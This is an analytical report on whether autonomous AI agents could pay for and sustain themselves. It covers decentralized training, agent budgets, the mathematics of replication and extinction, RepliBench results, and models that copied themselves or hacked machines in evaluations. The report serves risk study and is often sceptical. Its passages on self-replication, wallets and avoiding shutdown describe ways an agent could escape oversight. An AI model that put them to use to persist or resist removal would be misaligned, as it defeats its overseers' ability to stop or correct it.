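Compressing the weights from two bytes each to half a byte shrinks a 70-billion-weight model from 140 gigabytes to 35. The model also needs working memory to hold intermediate results for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text. A typical model of this size stores about a third of a megabyte per fragment of text, or 10 gigabytes for 30,000 fragments. Agents tend to need a lot of working memory because they keep rereading their instructions, earlier steps and tool output.

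Allen and colleagues' example of a much larger model is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights that can run on 16 H100s. DeepSeek published most of the weights at one byte each, so they take up about 671 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, which is slightly too little. Two servers have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 600 for working memory.

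The two servers should be close together. GPUs that share a model often split each layer of calculations between them and combine their results before starting the next layer. DeepSeek-R1 has 61 layers, so at two exchanges per layer, the GPUs must exchange results about 120 times for every fragment of text they generate. In a data centre, the delay before each exchange is a few millionths of a second. Between Amazon's data centres in Virginia and northern California, it is about 73 milliseconds, according to Allen and colleagues. At that distance, the exchanges would add almost nine seconds to every fragment, and a page of text would take more than an hour.

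Alternatively, each site could run half the layers and pass its results to the other. With one round trip per fragment, the model could write up to 14 fragments a second, which is slow but usable. The agent would depend on two owners, and the model would stop if either left. Allen and colleagues consider decentralized markets most promising for jobs without a deadline, such as reviewing documents. An agent that works unattended can often wait too.

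### Why training is harder

Each training step adjusts the weights using the gradient, which contains one number per weight. Training software usually also stores running averages of earlier gradients, so a common setup needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, eight times as much as running the model at two bytes per weight.

To train faster, developers put copies of the model on many groups of GPUs, and each group processes different text. The groups average their gradients after every step to keep the copies identical. Every group has to wait for the slowest one, and one failure can stall the whole run. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, even though Meta controlled the hardware.

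Internet connections make the averaging extremely slow. GPUs in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in one data centre exchange tens of gigabytes. A typical home connection uploads 60 megabits per second, which is less than a hundredth of a gigabyte. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that one update of a model with 671 billion weights would take about eight days at this speed. The model would need about 235,000 updates, so training would take about 5,000 years.

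### Exchanging less data

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a way for distant groups of GPUs to train together with far fewer exchanges:

1. Every participant starts with the same copy of the model and a different share of the training text.
2. Each one trains its copy separately for a fixed number of steps, for example 500.
3. It subtracts its new weights from the starting weights to find its total change.
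4. The participants average their changes.
5. They use the average to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier updates, and start again from the new version.

For example, suppose participants with 500-megabit-per-second connections train a model with 10 billion weights for 50,000 steps. At two bytes per weight, a gradient is 20 gigabytes. Averaging gradients moves about twice that much over each connection, which takes about 640 seconds.

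| Steps between exchanges | Exchanges | Data per participant | Time spent on exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 2,000 terabytes | 370 days |
| 100 | 500 | 20 terabytes | 3.7 days |
| 500 | 100 | 4 terabytes | 18 hours |

The copies diverge between exchanges, so their average could be worse than any single copy. But in the main experiment by Douillard and colleagues, eight participants who exchanged updates every 500 steps produced a slightly better model than ordinary training did with the same amount of computation. The largest model the researchers tested, however, had only 400 million weights.

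The number of participants may matter more. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre. Douillard and colleagues found no such loss, but each participant they added also brought more computation and text, which could have hidden it.

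Participants can also compress their updates. SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 14 bits, 2 for its size and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Participants carry most of what they left out over to the next update.

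Another option is to divide the model itself, so that each participant holds a few layers and passes intermediate results to the next. This lets people with small GPUs help train a model that none of them could store alone. This approach also becomes more efficient as models get larger. If the layers are twice as wide, participants send about twice as much data but do about four times as much computation, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data.

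Researchers are still improving these methods. In November 2026, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues proposed *SPICE*, in which each participant exchanges compressed updates with only some of the others. They report that quality drops less as the number of participants grows than it does with earlier methods of this kind.

### What groups have trained so far

Prime Intellect finished INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, in November 2024. Nous Research followed with Consilience, which has 40 billion. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run with 72 billion weights on Bittensor, the family of markets described earlier. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes a run by Macrocosmos with 100 billion, and Avraham and colleagues describe Pluralis-8B. The computation figures below are based on six operations per weight for each fragment of training text.

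| Run | Reported | Weights | Text fragments | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once, selected by the developer |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Selected by the developer |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200 GPUs; about 17 contributed per round |
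| Orion-100B | Mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 GPUs in five US data centres |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone the run's software admitted; 330 contributed machines |

The number of weights is a poor measure of the size of these runs. Orion-100B has the most weights, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days because of the cost. That run used about one seven-hundredth as much computation as Covenant-72B's, and Cruz calls it a demonstration of the system rather than a complete training run.

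Other claims of large runs need similar caution. 0G Labs (2026) says in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025, well before Covenant-72B, and promises to retrain it publicly and release the weights and test results. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* a training demonstration with 176 billion weights on four machines connected by the internet. The part of Bittensor that hosted Covenant's run also hosted an open competition that produced dendriteholdings' smaller *Teutonic-I 10B*. Its planned successor has 110 billion weights, but the starting version that greyAll published as *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* contains only random numbers.

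#### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues compared several of the finished models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing, though it did better than chance on easier tests. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on almost twice as much text.

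Covenant-72B is good evidence that training over the internet doesn't have to ruin a model. The comparison with Llama 2 doesn't show that the method is as good as ordinary training, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant AI could use better training data. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says people would have enjoyed Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026."

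Covenant-72B would also be a poor choice for an agent. The chat version scored 63.9% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 79% for K2-Chat, a conventionally trained model of similar size. Covenant-72B was also trained on passages of at most about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), a length that an agent can reach by reading a few web pages.

Pluralis-8B's training error stayed close to that of a comparison model trained in one place. Its training was 63% as efficient as a conventional system with H100s, even though most of the contributed machines had consumer GPUs. Over 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

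### Who controlled the runs

Spreading a training run over many places doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's control of it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes hyperscalers that connect their own data centres from communities that train models over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a run of the first kind that would use 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. Allen and colleagues mention a smaller example, an Nvidia model with 340 billion weights trained in two data centres. One company can stop such a run at every site. INTELLECT-1, Consilience and Orion-100B involved more providers, but their developers chose the participants and could have excluded them.

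Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B are therefore the runs relevant to operator control. On Covenant's network, anyone could submit updates without approval. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, although the hardware requirements excluded most people. Cruz estimates that renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour.

A network that accepts strangers also has to deal with cheating and bad updates. In each round, Covenant's software tested some of the updates to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It penalised participants whose updates helped more with random text than with their assigned text, which suggested that they had copied someone else's work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round, and the software used updates from 16.9 of them.

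Covenant AI still ran much of the project. It changed the training schedule when participation was lower than planned, and changed the settings again when progress slowed. It also did the final training for the chat version separately. Participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, a conventional internet company that could presumably have closed their accounts. No one needed permission to join, but a few organisations could have stopped or at least seriously disrupted the run.

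Pluralis Research also had a gatekeeper program that checked each newcomer's software and assigned them a part of the model. According to Avraham and colleagues, no single party has all the weights. If this is strictly true, an agent couldn't download the model and would depend on the network to run it. But services hosted by Pluralis saved copies of the run's progress, so the company may have been able to assemble the whole model.

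Covenant AI published the weights of Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone use them. This matters more to an agent than how Covenant AI trained the model, because nobody can take back downloaded copies. The same is true of open-weight models trained in a company's data centre, many of which are better than Covenant-72B. Decentralized training would matter much more to agents if companies stopped publishing weights.

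### How far it could grow

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B was still being trained then, but its total is in the same range as the runs Epoch AI counted, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ operations. Frontier models have probably used more computation since then.

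Decentralized runs were growing by a factor of about 20 a year, compared with 5 for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doubts this will happen, because the fast growth started from tiny projects and there may not be enough willing participants to sustain it.

Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how many participants decentralized training might attract. Folding@home, the largest project of its kind, used volunteers' computers for protein research. At its peak speed, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, similar to the computation used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same amount spent on AI hardware could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralized networks could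 grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but probably won't reach frontier scale this decade.

The more optimistic comparison, with Bitcoin, depends on a training network being able to pay its participants as well as Bitcoin pays miners. Bitcoin mining machines can't train AI models, so participants would have to buy other hardware. Frontier companies are unlikely to pay participants because they can build their own data centres, which train models more efficiently.

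### What training costs

Allen and colleagues found that decentralized projects don't typically report their total spending on computation and communication, but the published details of Covenant-72B allow a rough estimate of its cost. Each contributor processed about 11.8 million fragments of text per round, so 17 contributors would have needed about 5,500 rounds to train the model, or 81 days at 21 minutes per round. Renting their machines for that long at $50 an hour each would cost about $1.6 million, or $2.4 million with the participants whose updates the software didn't use. This leaves out staff, storage and earlier experiments.

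Cruz argues that Orion's approach is cheaper because 16 of its A100 GPUs, enough for one copy of the model, cost as little as $20 an hour. Joining also costs less, since a participant can contribute a single GPU for $1.25 an hour. But a B200 does about seven times as many calculations per second as an A100, so Covenant's $50 an hour buys about 3.5 times as much computation for 2.5 times the price. Orion also trained at only about 65% of the speed of the same GPUs in one place.

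An agent could improve an existing model for less money than it would take to train one from scratch. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model for a particular job, uses much less text and can sometimes change only a small part of the weights. Scattered machines can also help with reinforcement learning, because much of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing open-weight model with 32 billion weights. The machines that produced the attempts did about four times as much computation as those that updated the weights, and they could keep working from a slightly outdated copy of the model until the next one arrived.

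## Whether an agent can pay for its own running

A rented machine costs money every hour, even when the agent on it earns nothing. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April 2026 paper by Qu, Zhao, Zhang and Song, sets out what an agent would need to pay such bills indefinitely without a human sponsor. The self-sovereign agent it describes, introduced earlier as a system that supports itself without continuing human participation, has four properties:

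- Operational independence: it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without real-time supervision.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money or computing credit to keep running.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself to other machines, so no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

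The paper assumes that the developer chooses the agent's ultimate goal, such as survival or steady revenue, and that the agent never changes it. "Self-sovereign" therefore describes only how hard the agent is to stop.

Agents could reach this point in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor, by ending the program or withdrawing its access |
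| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold money, buy services and cover its costs | Whoever controls its machine or an account it needs |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Start copies on new machines and pass on its keys and memory | Anyone who removes copies faster than new ones start, or a change in conditions that the copies can't adapt to |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single organisation, according to the paper |

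The paper counts Truth Terminal and Spore.fun as partial examples. It notes that most such agents have only one source of income, usually a memecoin, so a change in a platform's rules could ruin them.

### The weekly budget

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least equals its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries.

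An agent's running costs include inference (running the model), tools (outside software services), cloud (servers and storage), transactions (fees for cryptocurrency payments) and retries (failed attempts).

The paper cites figures for one agent's earnings and one model's running cost, but doesn't work through an example. In a LinkedIn post, a developer named Benavides reported that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, an AI company, says its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour. At that rate, running the model all week would cost about $168 (24 × 7 × $1), leaving about $32 from earnings of $200.

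The $200 is one week's revenue, or about 10 cents per blog post, and the only evidence for it is the developer's own post. A small cut in the platform's rates could eliminate the surplus. If the platform paid by bank transfer, a person or company must also have owned the account. MiniMax sells the model, and its figure applies only to certain configurations. The remaining $32 would have to cover the other four costs. The two figures also describe different systems, so an agent running on M2.5 might not have earned the $200.

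An agent that didn't want to depend on an account with MiniMax could rent GPUs and run an open-weight model itself. DeepSeek-R1, the model with 671 billion weights described earlier, can run on 16 H100s. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the weekly bill is

16 × $2 × 168 = $5,376,

or about 27 times the blogging agent's revenue. Actual prices vary. Eight newer B200s would also have enough memory, and at Cruz's estimate of $50 an hour for all eight, they would cost $8,400 a week.

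These figures also leave out tools, fees and failed attempts, but they overstate the cost of running a single agent. A group of GPUs can process many requests at once, which is partly why companies can sell inference so cheaply. If 32 agents shared the 16 H100s, each would pay $168 a week, the same as for MiniMax's model. An agent with no one to share with would pay for unused capacity.

A smaller model would be cheaper to run. An agent with $200 a week can spend $1.19 an hour on everything. Cruz's price for one A100, an older GPU, is $1.25 an hour, just over that limit. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can run a compressed model with 70 billion weights. However, an agent using a weaker model may also earn less.

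*Self-Sovereign Agent* accepts that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods, and that researchers lack good benchmarks that measure revenue and cost together. It reasonably replies to sceptics that an agent doesn't need to be profitable at every kind of work, or all the time. An agent that ran for one hour a day would pay about $7 a week at MiniMax's price. But a machine would have to restart it each day, and whoever controlled that machine could leave the agent off.

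### Running out before the money arrives

Even an agent whose average income exceeds its costs can go broke. Suppose an agent spends $168 a week and has a 10% chance each week of earning $2,000, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected revenue is $200 a week, which is above break-even. If it starts with enough money for four weeks, the chance that it earns nothing in that time is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It would need enough savings for 29 weeks, or $4,872, to bring the chance of running out before its first payment below 5%.

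The paper recognises that agents need reserves for this reason. It also warns that small mistakes can accumulate over a long task because an agent keeps relying on its own earlier output. An operator who noticed that an agent was losing money could correct it or add funds, but an agent without an operator would have to find the error itself. Changing its strategy might help, but it might also break something that used to work.

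An agent with a large gift could run for years without earning anything. The $50,000 in bitcoin that Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would have covered running costs of a dollar an hour for almost six years, if bitcoin's price had stayed the same. The same money would have rented the 16 H100s for only about nine weeks. The break-even condition therefore determines whether an agent can run indefinitely, but is little help in estimating how long it might outlast its operator.

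### How copies can still die out

An agent that covers its costs on one machine still stops if someone turns the machine off. At the third level, the agent tries to avoid this by starting copies elsewhere. *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the condition for persistence as

λ > μ,

where λ is the rate at which new copies start and μ is the rate at which others remove them.

How often an agent can start new copies depends on its budget. An agent with a weekly surplus of $32 that gives each new copy $672, enough for four weeks' running costs, can afford one copy every 21 weeks. Each copy would have to last more than 21 weeks on average for the number of copies to grow. An agent that barely breaks even therefore has very little protection against removal.

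Starting copies faster than others remove them is also no guarantee of survival. Suppose each copy starts new ones at a constant rate λ, others remove it at a constant rate μ, and what happens to one copy doesn't affect the rest. Let q be the probability that a single copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The first event is a removal with probability μ/(λ + μ), and the line ends. Otherwise the copy starts another, and both lines must die out, which has probability q². This gives

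q = (μ + λq²)/(λ + μ),

which rearranges to

(λq − μ)(q − 1) = 0.

The solutions are q = 1 and q = μ/λ. When λ is greater than μ, the second is correct. For n copies, extinction requires all n lines to die out, so its probability is (μ/λ)ⁿ.

If copies start twice as often as they are removed, the ratio of removals to starts, μ/λ, is one half. An agent with one copy then dies out half the time, even though it meets the condition for persistence. An agent with ten copies dies out with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If removals are 90% as frequent as starts, an agent with ten copies dies out about 35% of the time. An operator or host therefore has the best chance of stopping an agent while it has only a few copies.

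### One decision that removes every copy

The low risk for ten copies depends on each removal being independent of the others. Copies of the same agent usually share a lot, such as their code or the company that supplies their model. A copy may contain only the agent's instructions, memory and keys, and send every request to the same model company as the other copies. That company could stop all ten by closing one account.

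Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a supplier cuts off every copy of an agent. The chance that this happens within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, regardless of the number of copies.

Even an incomplete removal can greatly raise the risk of extinction. Suppose several hosting companies act together against ten copies, and each copy has a 90% chance of being found and removed. A copy that escapes still has a 50% chance of its line dying out later, as before. The line from each original copy therefore ends with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and all ten lines end with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, compared with about 0.1% without the coordinated removal.

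*Self-Sovereign Agent* describes three ways an agent's copies could hold money: each has its own wallet, all share one with the developer, or each keeps its own and pays part of its surplus into a shared one. According to the paper, the two arrangements with a shared wallet will probably appear first because they let developers profit. If all the copies depend on a single wallet, the developer can stop new ones from starting by withdrawing the money. If each copy has only its own wallet, the developer gives up both the income and this control.

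### A simulated fleet of servers

Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026), in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, tested how a group of servers might fund and copy itself. The servers follow fixed rules, without using an AI model. Each one shares freely licensed videos, has a bitcoin wallet and pays €98 a month in rent. Every 12 hours, its software checks whether to extend the lease or, if the wallet holds enough spare money, to rent and set up another server. A server that is about to run out of money sends what it has left to the richest server it can find.

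The researchers ran the actual software on a simulated payment network and rental market. In the first test, they gave one server €10,000 and no income. It multiplied to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, but the last one expired on day 153. The same €10,000 would have rented a single server for more than eight years. Copying protected the group against losing one machine, but it used up the money about 20 times as fast.

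In the second test, the researchers supplied regular income and paused it whenever the group reached 60 servers, because their computer couldn't handle many more. The group survived for all 510 simulated days, during which 268 servers started and 190 expired. But the researchers had set the income at ten times the rent, partly because the simulated network lost about half the payments. The test shows that the copying software works when money is plentiful, but it doesn't show that customers would provide the money. Storage on these servers would cost about €241 per terabyte each month, roughly ten times the commercial price.

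The servers also differed in how much money they kept in reserve when they made a copy. During periods with income, the half that kept less copied themselves about 50% faster, and they did not expire more often when income stopped. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that similar selection among AI agents could favour copies that make money more efficiently or resist interference better. In the simulation, selection acted on a single setting, and income always returned fairly soon. A long period without income might have favoured the servers with larger reserves.

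This group would be easy to stop in practice. All its servers come through one hosting marketplace, so a failure or policy change there would affect them all. Each server also checks the same code repository once a minute and installs any update. Whoever controls the repository could shut down the whole group with one change, which makes the software easier to shut down centrally than many ordinary programs. Dogariu and Pouwelse plan to replace this update process with one in which users vote on updates.

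### What AI models can do in tests

An AI agent would also need the skills to rent machines and set up copies of itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests these skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 simplified tasks, including buying computing power from a cloud company and passing the identity checks of financial services.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives combined results for 11 of the tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models reached more than 60% by summer 2025. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them. The combined score covers very different tasks, so a model could reach 60% without reliably passing an identity check.

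A real attempt would require several of these steps in a row. If an agent had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four steps, it would complete all four 13% of the time. It could repeat some steps after a failure, but a failed identity check might also alert the company. The institute concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled environment, and it had no evidence that they tried to replicate spontaneously. Models have improved since then, so these results probably understate what the best ones can do now.

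*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports tests in which models broke into computers and copied themselves onto them. An agent running on stolen computing power would not have to pay rent for it, so it could break even much more easily, but it would lose a machine whenever the owner noticed the agent and removed it. The paper also says that leading models have tried to copy themselves in controlled evaluations. This doesn't necessarily contradict the institute's finding, because an evaluation can give a model a reason to try.

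METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has analysed "rogue replication", in which agents outside human control acquire resources and multiply. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, METR found no decisive barriers to large-scale rogue replication, potentially with agents doing the work of millions of people. Its analysis covers income from fraud and ways to obtain computing power without a legal identity, which suggests that providers check their customers unevenly.

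No decisive barrier prevents large-scale replication, but that doesn't make it likely. A million agents that each cost a dollar an hour would need $24 million a day. Fraud on that scale would give banks, police and computing companies strong reasons to cooperate, and their efforts could shut down many agents at once. A few dozen agents would need much less money and attract less attention.

#### How close the skills are

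*The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an estimate that autonomous replication requires the ability to complete tasks that take people weeks. It contrasts this with GPT-5, which succeeded half the time on software tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. More recently, in May 2026, METR put this figure at at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tests could not reliably measure longer tasks.

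*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites METR's finding that this length doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, 16 hours would become 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about nine months. But these figures are for tasks with clear goals, which the agent completes half the time. An agent that has to pay its rent every month needs to be more reliable, or at least able to recover from its failures.

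*On economics of a s i agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safety researchers give too little attention to the cost of computing power, since somebody has to pay for a dangerous agent to run. It predicts that an agent paired with a verifier could plausibly become self-sustaining from late 2027, if METR's trend continues and another parameter in the author's model stays near 0.70. This is one person's forecast, and a good verifier may be difficult to build, since the one the Center for AI Safety made for freelance work was too lenient.

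Agents may look for resources without explicit instructions. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in which agents in a simulated economy needed energy to keep operating. They produced goods, traded and sometimes supported one another, although the researchers had not told them to pursue economic goals. But the simulation rewarded productive work with the means to keep operating, so the experiments don't show that real customers would pay enough to keep such agents running.

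### The Automaton project

Sigil Wen, the developer behind Conway Research, claimed on X to have created the first AI that pays for its own existence, improves itself and replicates without human intervention, according to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*. He argues that agents now lack permission more than intelligence, because internet services assume their users are human. His Conway Terminal is meant to give agents direct access to services, with payments through x402, the stablecoin payment standard described earlier. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, publicly criticised the project.

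COAI Research's *Position* calls the claim that Wen's program, Automaton, can earn its own existence "provocative" and discusses it as part of a risk that people could gradually lose power to AI systems. A running automaton isn't enough to support the claim, because it may be spending its creator's money or money from selling a token to speculators. Only earning fees from customers would show that its work pays for its computing power.

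People also still do some of the work and pay some of the costs. On its project page, Conway Research invites programmers to contribute improvements and warns that some things may break. If Conway Cloud charged less than the servers cost Wen, he would be subsidising even an automaton that paid all its bills.

Counting only the automatons that are still running would also be misleading, because it leaves out those that ran out of money. If people launched 1,000 automatons and five were still running a year later, those five might just have been lucky or received larger gifts. A convincing record would follow every automaton from its launch, separate customers' payments from gifts and token sales, and compare those payments with the automaton's full running costs over several months.

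The original Spore.fun agent would not meet this standard. It still had money after almost five months, but it depended on a memecoin for funding, not on paying customers.

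## Whether permissionless money matters while frontier compute is concentrated

An agent that covered all its costs could still lose the model that makes its decisions. The main sceptical argument about permissionless money starts from this weakness:

1. To be dangerous without human help, an agent needs a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence.
2. Frontier models run only in data centres that a few companies own or rent.
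3. Those companies can cut off an agent's access at any time.

If all of this is true, money that nobody can freeze does little to help a dangerous agent, because the company that supplies the model can refuse to serve the agent however it pays.

### Buterin's objection to Automaton

Vitalik Buterin made the best-known version of this argument in reply to Sigil Wen, the developer of Automaton. According to CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, Wen announced his self-supporting AI on 17 February 2026 with a manifesto predicting that AI agents would soon greatly outnumber the internet's human users. Two days later Buterin answered that Automaton was not self-sovereign because it relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. He accused Wen of encouraging the belief that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored."

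Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) explains that Automaton wakes at intervals, checks its balance and does less when money runs low. A full wallet protects it only from running out of money. An automaton with a million dollars would still stop making decisions if its model supplier closed its account. Buterin's test, as Wu Shuo Blockchain reports it, is whether outside political or commercial forces can influence an agent, and having a wallet has little effect on that.

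The objection is convincing for Automaton as Wen presented it, but Wen could answer it by switching to an open-weight model on rented machines. Buterin would probably like that even less, because he also objected to what he calls "feedback distance", roughly how long it takes people to notice and correct what an AI is doing. He wrote that a long distance produces "slop" today and raises the risk of an irreversible disaster with more powerful AI. Dependence on a company that can close an automaton's account undermines Wen's claim, but it also keeps that distance shorter and is one of the remaining ways to correct the automaton.

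Buterin does not object to permissionless money itself. On the day of his reply he also promoted FOCIL, a planned change to Ethereum described in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). FOCIL would let several randomly chosen participants, in addition to the validator who proposes a block, each require it to include a short list of transactions. Together with a second proposal, this would give a payment 17 possible ways into the ledger, and Buterin expects it would almost certainly be included within about 24 seconds. These changes would make an agent's payments harder to block, but they would not protect the account it uses to access a model.

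### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

Companies often use AI chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. An agent that uses one of their models therefore depends on at least two companies, since the developer can close the agent's account and the cloud company can turn off the machines.

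Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in November. The campus has about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 follows with 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. The order is uncertain because Epoch AI works partly from satellite images and permits, and one in five of its estimates is off by a factor of more than 1.4. The trend is clearer than the order, with the computing power of the largest site doubling every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output.

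These figures are strong evidence that only a few companies can train the most capable models, but much weaker evidence about who could run one. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Running DeepSeek-R1, the large open-weight model described earlier, takes 16 H100s, less than one millionth of that total. Two servers with eight H100s each together draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, or one fifty-thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity.

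The frontier developers also don't use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the computing power of all AI chips in operation, and that the five best-equipped developers together had less than half. The remaining chips are used to recommend videos, generate images, run open-weight models and do many other jobs. Developers don't publish the sizes of their closed models (those whose weights they keep secret), but plenty of hardware outside these companies could probably run them.

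Frontier models stay in a few companies' data centres mainly because the companies guard the weights. If somebody stole or leaked a model's weights, that model could run elsewhere the same week, even if chip ownership had not changed. The sceptical argument therefore depends more on the security of the weights than on the 71% figure.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The argument also depends on how good open-weight models are. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months and 7 points. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, puts the gap at roughly three to seven months on the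 same index since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

The most capable models at any given moment are closed, but open-weight models lag them by only a few months. If a closed model gains an ability in January that makes agents dangerous, an open-weight model may have it by May. In that case, the concentration of frontier models gives people time to prepare but does not keep the ability out of reach.

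How much a lag matters depends on how fast models improve. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every D months, a model that is L months behind can complete tasks that are

2^(−L/D)

times as long. With METR's doubling time of about four months, a four-month lag means tasks half as long, and a seven-month lag means tasks 30% as long. When the best closed model manages 16 hours, open-weight models would manage about eight hours or just under five.

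This assumes that the lag on Epoch AI's index also applies to long tasks, which is doubtful. Interconnects points out that the index and a rival comparison by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models in a simple setup with a command line and a fixed limit on text. Developers train their models to work in more elaborate agent software, such as Claude Code, so either open-weight or closed models might do better there than the index suggests. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test of spatial reasoning, using photographs of half-built furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind.

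More recent models suggest that the gap matters in practice but does not prevent open-weight models from doing valuable work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that two such models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, it says, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

The hardware can be modest. Buterin runs Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion weights, on a laptop at up to 90 fragments of text per second, according to LeoDex's *Vitalik Buterin Builds Self-Sovereign AI Setup, Calls for Ethereum-Specific Models*. Because the model runs locally, no company could cut it off by closing an account. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model of this size takes up 17.5 gigabytes. Running all day at that speed, it would write almost 8 million fragments.

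But the four-month figure describes the best open-weight models, which are usually much larger than Buterin's. An agent that can afford only one cheap GPU is further behind than the index implies, and running a model like Kimi K3 means paying for several servers. Some hosts also run open-weight models badly, for example by compressing them too much, and an agent that has to take whatever host accepts it may end up with a bad one.

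### How much ability an agent needs

"Dangerous" autonomy combines several abilities, and they don't all require a frontier model.

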